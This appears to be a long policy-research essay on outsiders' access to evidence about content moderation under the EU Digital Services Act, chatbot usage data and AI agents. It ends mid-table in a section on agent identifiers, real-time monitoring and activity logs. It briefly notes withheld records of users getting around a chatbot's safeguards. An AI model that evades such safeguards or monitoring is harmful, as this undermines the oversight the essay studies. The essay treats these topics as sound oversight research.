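The European Commission opened its public database of moderation decisions on 25 September 2023. Researchers could download records without any platform's permission, so the database was an early test of how much outsiders could learn from data that the DSA requires companies to provide. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed the database's first four months, comparing 439 million statements of reasons from eight very large platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports.

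### 439 million decisions

The platforms filed statements at very different rates. The last column below divides each platform's statements by its monthly users in the EU.

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Monthly users (millions) | Statements per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 235.1 | 125.0 | 1,881 |
| Pinterest | 72.7 | 124.0 | 586 |
| Facebook | 95.8 | 259.0 | 370 |
| YouTube | 22.1 | 416.6 | 53 |
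| Instagram | 11.2 | 259.0 | 43 |
| Snapchat | 1.4 | 102.0 | 14 |
| X | 0.6 | 126.1 | 5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.05 | 45.2 | 1 |

TikTok filed more than half of the statements, and about 390 times as many per user as X. Part of that gap comes from X's incomplete reporting. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) found in *The DSA Transparency Database* that X had filed 466,000 statements over the database's first 100 days, while its transparency report listed more than 2 million moderation actions for the same period. Correcting for this would still leave TikTok's rate roughly 90 times X's. The database cannot show whether TikTok is stricter, hosts more content that breaks its rules, or counts its decisions differently.

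Papaevangelou and Votta report that platforms made the "vast majority" of decisions automatically. They give no overall percentage, and one would mean little because it would mostly describe TikTok. X's statements, by contrast, describe every decision as manual and made on the day of detection. Yet X's transparency reports mention automated tools, a contradiction that Drolsbach and Pröllochs had also noted in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that X's data are unreliable.

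The platforms applied 99.13 per cent of the decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, even though EU countries have different laws on speech. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported country-specific decisions. This uniformity is consistent with earlier research. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) found that platforms mostly restrict content for breaking their own rules and seldom cite national or EU law.

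Automated decisions were also faster. When TikTok detected content manually in France, the median delay before it acted was more than 30 days, and some of YouTube's median delays exceeded 100 days. These figures do not establish that human review causes the delays, because platforms may give their reviewers the hardest cases, and a complaint about an old video can look like a slow response.

Papaevangelou and Votta argue from these patterns that platforms moderate like factories, with fast, uniform decisions that can miss context, and that the DSA may entrench this approach. The database supports the first claim much better than the second, because it has no records from before the law took effect and so cannot show whether the DSA made moderation less careful. They also complain that the records cover a vast number of decisions but contain very little about each one, which is easier to confirm.

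### A record without the post

The following record is invented, but it uses the kinds of information that the studies describe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Platform | A video site |
| Decision | Removal of a video |
| Ground | Breach of the site's rules on self-harm |
| Detection | Automated |
| Decision process | Automated |
| Territory | European Economic Area |
| Video posted | 3 November 2023 |
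| Decision made | 3 November 2023 |
| Language | Not reported |
| Link or identifier for the video | None |

The record would be the same whether the video showed a teenager describing how she had stopped hurting herself or gave instructions for self-harm. Removing the first was probably a mistake, while the site was right to remove the second within hours. An outsider can use the record to count removals or measure delays, but cannot tell whether a decision was good, even with more records of the same kind.

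A small sample with the content attached would help a great deal. If reviewers examined $n$ randomly chosen removals and judged a share $p$ of them to be mistakes, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would be about

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.
$$

With 400 videos, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points. For judging whether removals are justified, 400 records with their videos would therefore be more useful than 439 million without them. The links that Leerssen proposed would not work for removed posts, so the platform would have to keep copies and show them to vetted researchers in a secure environment. Someone other than the platform would also have to draw the sample.

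The database also omits details about whose content is removed and at whose request. None of the eight platforms reported the language of the content, so nobody can use these records to check whether moderation is worse in less widely spoken languages. TikTok, YouTube and X classed most content flagged by third parties under "other types of notifications", a label that could cover an ordinary user or an organisation. Platforms do not have to submit statements for removals ordered by courts or authorities, so the database is a poor source of evidence on government pressure.

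These gaps can make even a very large study inconclusive. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions to see how platforms responded to the 2024 European Parliament election, but could not determine whether platforms had left their practices unchanged or had changed them in ways the data did not capture. Unchanged practices would be a reason to investigate the platforms, while uncaptured changes would be a reason to improve the database.

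### Posts missing from the research APIs

Platforms usually give eligible researchers public data through a research API. Finding out what an API leaves out requires a separate record of what users saw. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, created one with two sock puppets, which are researcher-controlled accounts that browse like ordinary users. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other scrolled through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, more than 4,000 posts in all.

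Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer looked for the same posts in Meta Content Library and TikTok's research API. They report that researchers could access about 50 per cent of the Instagram posts and 75 per cent of the TikTok posts.

The Instagram figure is out of date. It reflects a rule under which Meta gave full access only to data from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35 per cent of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the cutoff to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 in November 2025. In the same feed, these cutoffs would exclude 11.45 and 2.47 per cent of posts, respectively.

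The TikTok figure combines posts that the API withheld with posts that were no longer on the platform. Bekavac and Mayer found that 17.7 per cent of the videos were offline by 17 February 2025 and 23.3 per cent by 4 March. They queried the API in the following weeks and months, so videos that had gone offline could account for most of the quarter of posts that were missing.

At each check, between about a third and two fifths of the missing videos had passed 100,000 plays. At the last check, about 54 per cent of political videos were still online, compared with 79 per cent of the others. But the software that classified the videos searched for content about one party, the AfD, and political videos made up only about a tenth of one account's feed, so the difference may not hold for political content in general. The study could not establish why each video had disappeared.

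Researchers are not allowed to keep their own copies either. Meta sends them lists of posts that have become unavailable and requires them to delete the data, and TikTok requires them to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days. A study of election misinformation that follows these rules will lose the posts that moderators removed, which may be the ones it most needs. The APIs also exclude livestreams and Instagram Stories, which disappear within a day unless the user saves them.

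Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, distinguished videos that the API withheld from videos that were no longer public. They requested about 260,000 TikTok videos drawn from data that users had donated, and the API initially failed to return 70,239 of them. The researchers then looked for these on TikTok's website and repeated the API requests. About 36 per cent were no longer public, and the API returned another 18 per cent after several attempts. The remaining 46 per cent, roughly one in eight of the full set, were public but unavailable through the API.

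The researchers could explain some of these absences. According to TikTok's documentation, the API excludes Canadian creators, and the researchers found that it also left out advertisements. But they could not explain 21 per cent of the initial failures, equal to nearly 6 per cent of the whole collection. The API also omitted videos posted by TikTok itself, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a proposed American ban.

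A second test used 339 creators whose videos appeared in the German For You feed in May 2025. The API returned all ten sampled videos for 69.3 per cent of the creators and none for 1.5 per cent. The creators with none included the British newspaper *The Sun*. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues shared their report with TikTok before publication and agreed to meet its API team, but TikTok had not publicly explained the gaps by then.

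The API's error messages did not give the reason a video was missing, which can mislead researchers who have no second source. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) received at most 65 per cent of the 72,000 videos it requested and took the shortfall to indicate how much content was private or deleted. Given the later test, researchers can no longer safely assume this.

### Missing details and wrong counts

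An API may return a post but leave out much of its metadata. The widely repeated figure that APIs remove up to 83 per cent of it comes from a July 2023 count, when TikTok's API offered 32 fields and its website received 186. TikTok has since added fields, including labels for election content. For Instagram, Bekavac and Mayer examined a single post and found 236 fields in the browser and 100 in the API.

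The contents of the missing fields matter more than their number, since many may be technical details of no use to an overseer. However, some of the fields that Instagram sends to browsers but not to researchers have names such as "integrity_review_decision" and "sharing_friction_info", which suggest a moderation verdict and a measure to slow sharing. Meta does not document these fields, so their exact meaning is uncertain. If the names are accurate, Meta already sends users' devices some of the information researchers need to study how it intervenes.

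Engagement counts have been wrong too. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams with separate access compared TikTok's API with its website, one for videos about tobacco and the other for videos about elections. For data collected before July 2024, the API regularly gave view counts several orders of magnitude too low, so a video with a million views might have appeared to have a few thousand. According to Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, TikTok seems to have fixed the problem in September 2024, but they know of no public record of changes to the API and the faults those changes addressed. Without such a record, readers of older studies cannot easily tell which results the error affected.

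In *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) compared API data with manual counts for videos that British and American comedians posted from 2020 to 2022. The API reported fewer views but more comments and shares than the manual counts. Bai and Gu made the manual counts between April and July 2023 and collected the API data in April 2024, so the videos could have gained comments and shares in between. The lower view counts are harder to explain, since a video's view count should not fall.

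Bai and Gu also found that the API supplied transcripts for only about 10 per cent of videos, and that this share varied with the creator's gender and nationality. Their sample had only 14 creators, all working in English, and the imbalance was in transcripts, so their results do not support Stravato Emes's broader claim that API coverage is skewed towards English-speaking men.

Comparing two sources does not always show which one is wrong. *WhichTok?* (2026) found that a commercial scraper returned TikTok videos with much higher engagement than those from the research API. The scraper might favour popular videos, the API might under-represent them, or both samples might be skewed.

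### Auditors and a changing recommender

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. Auditors can interview staff and inspect internal records, so their reports could fill some of the gaps in public data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by the accounting firm EY, with the report on TikTok by its competitor KPMG. The audits covered August 2023 to June 2024.

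The DSA requires platforms that offer several recommendation options to let users choose between them. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. For YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after a change of setting and concluded that the choice affected them, but did not publish the size of the effect. KPMG reported that it could not determine whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about some of the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders.

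TikTok received a negative conclusion on this point because KPMG attempted a harder test and admitted that it could not complete it. The other platforms received positive conclusions, so someone who read only the conclusions might infer that TikTok's controls were worse. The audits were equally uneven on the ban on profiling minors for advertising. EY accepted the ages that Facebook and Instagram users had stated, while for YouTube it reported that the site identified minors with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figure. The confidential versions of these reports may contain more testing, but the public cannot see it and so cannot rely on it.

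KPMG's difficulty seems only partly due to a built-in limit of audits that examine a system at one moment, though Solarova and colleagues attribute it to that limit. KPMG said its problem was a lack of evidence, and a dated log of changes, with saved versions of the models, would have given it much more. But saved models would not recreate last year's feeds without the videos, viewing histories and user reactions of the time.

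The proposed remedy is "algorithmic auditing", in which simulated users browse a platform for days or weeks while software records what they receive. In the paper's example, auditors create accounts for 14-to-17-year-olds and for young adults with the same interests, then count the ads that match those interests. If the minors do not receive significantly fewer such ads, the auditors conclude that the platform is profiling them. This inference is faulty, because a small test can miss a real difference between the groups. A better test would be to give the minors' accounts different interests from one another and check whether each account's ads match its interests.

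The systems that simulated users test also change over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of TikTok's recommender more than three and a half years after its reference study and could reproduce the findings only poorly. An old audit is therefore weak evidence about a platform's current behaviour, and an overseer who wants to know when a recommender changed needs to run the same test repeatedly.

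### What enforcement could fix

Many of these faults could be fixed without new technology. A platform could return every public post that a researcher requests, give a reason when it cannot, and publish dated notices of errors in its counts. Meta widened access to Instagram data by lowering the follower cutoff to 100 only 17 days after the Commission's preliminary finding against the company in October 2025. The speed of the change suggests that the old cutoff was a policy choice rather than a technical necessity, though the timing does not prove that the finding prompted the change.

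The Commission can also improve its own instruments. Since July 2025, it has required platforms to use common templates for their transparency reports, which makes the reports easier to compare with one another and with the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that the first reports to use the templates cover the second half of 2025. The Commission could also require platforms to report the language of moderated content and state more clearly who flagged it, though platforms would still be reporting on themselves.

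Enforcement depends on independent data collection, because a regulator that looked only at the API would not have found the missing videos. Yet TikTok's research terms forbid scraping, and both TikTok and Meta restrict linking their research data to outside datasets. Bekavac and Mayer had to scrape and link data to measure what was missing, and they call for explicit permission to scrape public data. The Commission's decision against X supports their position on scraping, at least until the EU courts rule on it.

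Other limits would survive good enforcement. Someone who deletes a post about their own self-harm has a strong claim that researchers should delete it too, even though this weakens the record. Platforms could preserve anonymous totals, such as how many people saw the deleted posts on a topic, or keep the posts briefly in a secure environment. Either compromise would sacrifice some evidence or some privacy. Nobody can recover a livestream that no one recorded, or find out what last year's recommender would have shown to a new user. (Whether an outsider can prove that a company's records are complete is a more general problem, which a later section takes up.)

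### Evidence from users

Stravato Emes objects that platform data leave out the effects on users, and better enforcement would not resolve this. The proposed remedy is to collect short, frequent self-reports, a method from fields such as clinical psychology, where researchers use it because people remember past moods poorly. Under existing law, regulators could compare these reports with platform records.

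The argument is sound but slightly overstated. Platform data record some effects on people, such as a user closing the app after a distressing video or searching for more like it. They cannot show why the user did so or how the video made them feel. Both questions are central when a regulator judges harm to minors, and no improvement to an API would answer them.

A different weakness of self-reports is that they do not establish causes. If teenagers report more distress on days when they watch many body-image videos, the videos may have upset them, or they may have watched more because they were already upset. Researchers could address this by randomly reducing such videos for some participants and comparing the reports, as the independent experiment on X did with hostile political posts. But that experiment used a browser extension, and teenagers mostly use these services through phone apps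 that outsiders cannot easily alter.

Panels are also too small to detect rare harms. If recommendations drove one teenager in 1,000 into a crisis, the chance that a random panel of 200 would include even one such case is

$$
1-0.999^{200}\approx 0.18.
$$

Asking each participant five questions a day for two weeks would produce 14,000 answers, but they would still come from only 200 people. The most vulnerable people might also be the least likely to volunteer or keep answering. User-side evidence is therefore better suited to studying common, milder effects, such as worse mood or lost sleep, than the most serious ones.

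Researchers would also need to know what each participant had seen, which the platforms' personal data exports don't reliably show. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compared such exports with logs of test accounts' activity. TikTok's exports included everything the accounts had recently watched, but Instagram's left out videos watched in the Reels feed, even though they recorded "likes" on those videos. A panel studying Reels would have to record participants' screens as well as ask how they felt, and the recordings would raise the same privacy problem with friends' posts that Citizen Browser did.

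## Outside observation of how people use AI, 2023 to 2026

A researcher can see what Instagram recommends by opening an account and scrolling, but opening a ChatGPT account doesn't show what other people ask it or how it answers them. A social media post has an address and an audience, so outsiders can request it through an API or record it on a volunteer's screen. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, and usually only that user and the company have a copy. The answers also vary with the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, so one user's answers don't reliably show what others receive.

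Outsiders can still audit a chatbot by sending it their own prompts and judging the replies. Marsh (2026) writes in *We Need Google Trends for AI* that these audits are fairly easy to run, but that a company's official API may give different answers from the chatbot people use, and that companies often block attempts to automate the chatbot.

A more serious problem is that an audit measures how often a prompt gets a harmful answer, but not how often people send that prompt. The total number of harmful answers depends on both:

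$$
H=\sum_i n_i\,q_i
$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times people send prompt $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of replies to it that are harmful. A prompt sent ten times with a harmful share of 90 per cent produces nine harmful replies, while one sent five million times with a harmful share of 1 per cent produces 50,000. Auditors can estimate $q_i$ from outside, but they need usage data to estimate $n_i$. A regulator who wants to know how a chatbot responds to teenagers who mention self-harm must also learn how teenagers bring the subject up.

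Real conversations can also be much longer than test conversations. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed transcripts that users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI, had donated to researchers. The 47 Replika transcripts in the analysis averaged 564 turns. An auditor who sends a single prompt cannot observe how a chatbot behaves after several hundred turns.

### Proposals for access to usage data

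The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, was early to argue for giving researchers access to data on how people use AI, in its August 2024 report *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024).

The AI Disclosures Project, part of the Social Science Research Council in the United States, tried to measure how the lack of data had affected research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities had published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. Only 4 per cent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes questions about AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents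 as fact).

The 4 per cent figure is approximate. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify and sort the safety papers, and found the high-stakes topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The search would miss a paper on a chatbot's advice to patients if its abstract used unexpected words, and a paper that only tested a model on medical exam questions might be counted. The dataset was missing 92 abstracts. It also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe the testing of new models, and papers that appeared only on Meta's website.

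The study attributes the gap to commercial incentives, but universities have no product to protect and their share was only 6 per cent. Strauss and colleagues can explain both figures, because companies have the data but also a motive to avoid the subject, while academics lack the data. A simpler explanation, that both groups of researchers may prefer problems they can study in a laboratory, fits the figures equally well.

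The study proposes "structured access" to telemetry, the logs, traces and metrics that running systems record. Outside researchers would query it through a standard API, which is becoming more feasible as common formats for AI monitoring emerge. Telemetry could reveal things that a transcript does not, such as whether a safety filter intervened or which pages a search returned. Sharing it could also expose companies to lawsuits, so the study suggests a legal safe harbour for those that do. Protection for the act of sharing alone would give companies one less reason to refuse, but if it also covered the harms that the records revealed, companies could use disclosure to escape responsibility for them.

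Marsh proposes something more modest, modelled on Google Trends, which publicly charts interest in search topics without identifying who searched. An equivalent for chatbots would give everyone rough values of $n_i$. But the topic of a long conversation is harder to identify than that of a search query a few words long, so a public tool would depend on the same kind of automated classification as the companies' own reports.

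### How companies make their usage reports

Anthropic's system shows how the classification works. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as Clio, and the company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It uses the company's own model, Claude, to read conversations so that staff do not have to. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the steps:

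1. Researchers draw a random sample of conversations and write a fixed set of questions, such as "what task is the user working on?"
2. Claude answers every question for each conversation.
3. Software groups similar answers into clusters, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
4. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

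Each step loses information. Suppose a teenager asks how to hide scars on her arms. Claude might record the task as "advice on concealing scars", and the software might then put it in a large cluster about skincare. The published count would be accurate, but a regulator concerned with self-harm would have no reason to look at it.

Google's first report, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), analysed a much larger sample of 14,653,926 interactions from 6 to 19 April 2026. They came from the Gemini app, the Gemini API and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Filters first removed personal details, and a classifier separated work from other uses. Gemini models then summarised each conversation, software clustered the summaries, and the system discarded clusters with fewer than ten users. Google matched the remaining clusters to official lists of occupations,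 work tasks and everyday activities. It tested the process on invented conversations with known correct categories, and against human raters.

OpenAI's main study, *How people are using ChatGPT* (September 2025), covers consumer use and excludes business accounts. The company has since started OpenAI Signals, a regularly updated set of aggregate figures that it presents mainly as an aid to economic and workforce policy.

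Google and Anthropic also designed their main reports for economists. Iscenko and colleagues classify conversations by occupation, activity, intent and language, none of which indicates whether an answer harmed anyone. They had no access to the content of paid API requests, which include much business use, and their data omit Google Workspace and the AI summaries above ordinary search results. Strauss and colleagues had complained that Clio ignored business customers who reach Claude through its API, but Anthropic's regular reports now include them. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the January 2026 edition of the company's Economic Index covered one million API records and one million Claude.ai conversations.

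The reports are hard to compare. Google classed 14 per cent of conversational use as work, while Anthropic's figure for Claude.ai was 46 per cent. Claude may well have more professional users, but the companies also define and detect work differently. No outsider can run one company's classifier on the other's data to measure how much those differences affect the figures.

Surveys provide a partial check on measures based on chat logs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how they used AI in their jobs. They found that chat-log measures tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. For instance, an accountant who asks a chatbot to polish an email to a client may leave a record of text editing that doesn't mention accounting. The OECD's *How people are using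 GenAI chatbots* uses another outside measure, web traffic, which counts visits but cannot show what anyone asked.

Aggregation also hides rare harms. A problem that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would occur 10,000 times in a billion conversations, but only two or three times in a sample of 250,000, which is too few to meet a minimum of ten users.

### Outside researchers and Anthropic's data

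In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups investigate their own questions using its usage data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run and publish independent studies on its usage data.

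The terms were better in some respects than those of Meta's 2020 election project. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules, and it agreed that the groups could publish inconvenient findings. It also published the aggregate results each group received, so others can reanalyse them. But the groups' independence still depended on Anthropic's permission, because Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analyses and made the final decision about which results to share.

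The Stanford team's paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), analyses 249,834 conversations. It reports that in more than half of them people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, which the team could not check by reading a sample of the conversations.

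Anthropic warns that these judgements can mislead. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial, and it sometimes assumes the worst in its descriptions. The three groups tested their questions on a public dataset, WildChat, where they could read the conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than the Claude data, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had caused the problem. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying Claude conversations.

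Anthropic also altered or removed some clusters, which accounted for 4.28 per cent of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85 per cent in the Oxford study and 2.96 per cent in the METR study. The Oxford figure excludes the deleted question. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* describes the missing material as conversations that broke Anthropic's usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and held back only those that described how users had got around its safeguards. A reader of the Stanford paper alone could wrongly conclude that the data contain no misuse. It is sensible not to publish instructions for evading safeguards, but a regulator checking whether the safeguards work would need those records.

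### Conversations that users gave or shared

WildChat is the best-known independent source. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, offered access to OpenAI's models through its own interface on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and collected the conversations with users' explicit consent. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the dataset held 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release runs to July 2025.

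Because WildChat is public, researchers can ask questions that no company thought of and check the answers against the text. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 of its English conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. Some users asked for variations on the same story for months. A report organised around occupations would probably have missed them. A small number of heavy users dominated the fiction, so the share of conversations involving fiction does not show what share of users generated it.

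Researchers can also pay people for their chat histories. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, obtained more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 Americans who had agreed to sell their ChatGPT or Gemini histories through a data company, Measure Protocol. These histories come from the ordinary products rather than a research interface. But about 97 per cent of the health and finance conversations in the study were with ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about Gemini. Only the research team can access the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the team's classifications as they can with WildChat.

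A small part of chatbot use is public, because several services let users publish a conversation at a web address, where outsiders can scrape it. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 such conversations from five services. A newer collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), adds conversations every week and had 244,484 by September 2026. *sharetrawl* notes that public chat datasets run 6 to 12 months behind current use and often leave out harmful output. People who share a link were probably not writing for researchers, which reduces one source of bias, but they also did not agree to take part in a study.

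*compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service where people put questions to AI models and compare the answers. The service publishes the conversations, votes and reactions under an open licence, which brings it closer than any other source here to the public observatory that Rieder and Hofmann wanted. But people comparing two models on a government website may not ask what they would ask a companion app.

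Each source misses different people and different kinds of conversation:

| Source | Size | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | About 250,000 conversations in each of three studies | Business and API customers |
| Google's ATLAS | 14.65 million interactions | Content of paid API use; several large Google products |
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million conversations | People who never visit a site for developers; other companies' chatbots |
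| Paid donation (Wang and colleagues) | 2,626 people | Anyone outside the US or unwilling to sell their history |
| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | Everything that users chose not to publish |
| Donated companion chats | 553 transcripts | Conversations that users preferred to keep to themselves |

None of them is a good source on teenagers in distress. They may be reluctant to share conversations about their distress, and an aggregate report may not distinguish them from other users.

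Independent researchers also discard data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations that WildChat's labels marked as explicit or adversarial, and *When Chatbots Accommodate* kept only 145 of 553 donated transcripts after removing short ones and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. These exclusions were reasonable for the studies' research questions, and unlike with a company report, another researcher with access to the same transcripts can put the excluded ones back.

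### The AI Observatory

In August 2026 a group led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, released the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets. Reuel told the journalist Eileen Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, that there is no independent source to corroborate the company reports. The Observatory covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. Its sources include WildChat, publicly shared Grok chats, and sites where people vote on competing models' answers. The team labelled the conversations for 145 features, such as topic, style and sensitive content, and published the labels but did not redistribute the chats.

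The team also tested what a company's choice of scope does to the picture. It applied the work-focused filter from Anthropic's economic research to its own collection, and found that the filter would remove 48 per cent of the conversations. MINT Research reports how the topics differed:

| Topic | Conversations the filter would remove | Anthropic's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
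| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

The 48 per cent describes a collection in which WildChat's storytellers and people's publicly shared chats are prominent, not the share of Claude conversations that Anthropic discarded. The same filter might remove more or less of Claude's ordinary traffic. A study of work can reasonably leave out other uses, and Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams. But policymakers may treat a report on work as a description of AI use in general, and so underestimate the sensitive conversations that regulators most need to know about.

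The Observatory's comparisons between chatbots are less reliable. It found more coding with Anthropic's models, more homework help with ChatGPT, and more news and politics with Grok, where misinformation was also concentrated. But some of the Grok conversations came from chats that users had chosen to make public, and people may be more likely to publish an argument about politics than a request for help with a spreadsheet. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly warns about comparing WildChat with ShareChat, because the effects of how researchers collected the chats, where users lived and which model versions they used are hard to separate.

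Conversations in WildChat became longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025, which the Observatory team interprets as growing use of chatbots for companionship. The trend could also mean that different people were using WildChat's interface by 2025. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same users for several years or obtain figures from the companies.

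### The privacy case and the replies

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, often in more detail than they would post anywhere, and they describe friends and relatives who have not agreed to this. Deleting names may not protect any of these people, because a job, a town and a rare diagnosis can together identify someone. Aggregate figures can also reveal individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. Even if the system suppresses the last category, readers can work out that one person was highly frustrated.

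One reply is that researchers can learn a great deal without seeing any conversations. Anthropic gave a privacy team at Imperial College London the results of its pilot, two weeks, and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify someone. The team could not identify any user, although it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that these summaries were safe to publish. Because the team worked only from the summaries and public information, the test does not show that telemetry or full transcripts would be safe to share with outsiders.

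In its rules for the test, Anthropic also states that an unflattering finding about the company is a "research result, not a privacy harm". This commitment is useful because Facebook readily cited privacy when it shut out the New York University researchers.

Consent is a second reply, and it works well for people who choose to donate their conversations. But donors may withhold the ones that embarrass them, so a regulator relying on donations alone would see too little of the most sensitive use.

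The strongest privacy protections also make findings harder to check. If nobody may read the conversations, nobody can tell whether a cluster labeled "emotional distress" contains crises or minor annoyances. One compromise would be to publish the aggregate results widely and let a few vetted researchers read a small random sample in a secure environment. As with removed videos, a few hundred conversations would be enough to estimate how often a classifier is wrong. Some users would still object to a stranger reading their words, even without their names, and for the most sensitive subjects it may be right to use only conversations from people who have consented.

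### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

Until 2026 every form of access to chatbot data depended on the goodwill of companies or users. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

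ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU by October 2025 and later 159.1 million, far above the DSA's threshold. The dispute was over whether a chatbot is a search engine. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT composes an answer where a conventional engine returns a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the legal classification should depend on what the service does for its users, and the Commission decided the same way.

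ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires OpenAI to assess risks, undergo independent audits and provide access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe these duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. If a teenager confides in ChatGPT and it replies without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the conversation falls outside the rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to be settled only once the Commission begins to supervise the service.

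Article 40(12) is the part of the DSA that has worked best for researchers so far, but it will be of little use here because ChatGPT's conversations are not public, apart from shared links. Researchers will have to rely on the vetted-researcher route in Article 40(4). A team could, for example, ask how often searches about self-harm led to an answer that didn't mention where to get help, and seek permission to read a sample in a secure environment. Unlike the groups in Anthropic's pilot, the team would not need an invitation from the company.

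OpenAI files its DSA reports through an Irish company, so Ireland's media regulator, which rejected the application for TikTok data, would probably decide on a request for OpenAI's data. If OpenAI contested a request made in January 2027, the rules would allow the process to last until the end of August. OpenAI could also object on security or trade-secret grounds, and no vetted researcher has yet received this kind of data.

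The search-engine definition may not cover other chatbots. A companion app without web search would be hard to classify as a search engine however many users it had, even though its users' conversations may be among the most personal.

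## Observing AI agents and AI companies, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages, running code or filling in forms, with little supervision. A chatbot's user has a copy of any bad advice it gives, but when an agent submits a form on somebody else's website, the people affected may never have used the product and may not know an AI system was involved. AI companies also use some of their most capable systems only internally, where no outside user can donate a conversation or record a screen. In both cases, the company holds most of the evidence of what the system did.

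### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024), sets out the best-known proposals for observing agents. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, where, why and how, and assesses three ways of providing it.

An *agent identifier* shows the other party that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly which one. It could be a simple marker on a web request or a link to a record of the underlying model and the company that runs the agent. *Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that software or staff can stop them. An *activity log* stores the agent's inputs and outputs so that someone can later reconstruct what happened, as an engineer does with a trace.

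| Measure | Who can use it | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
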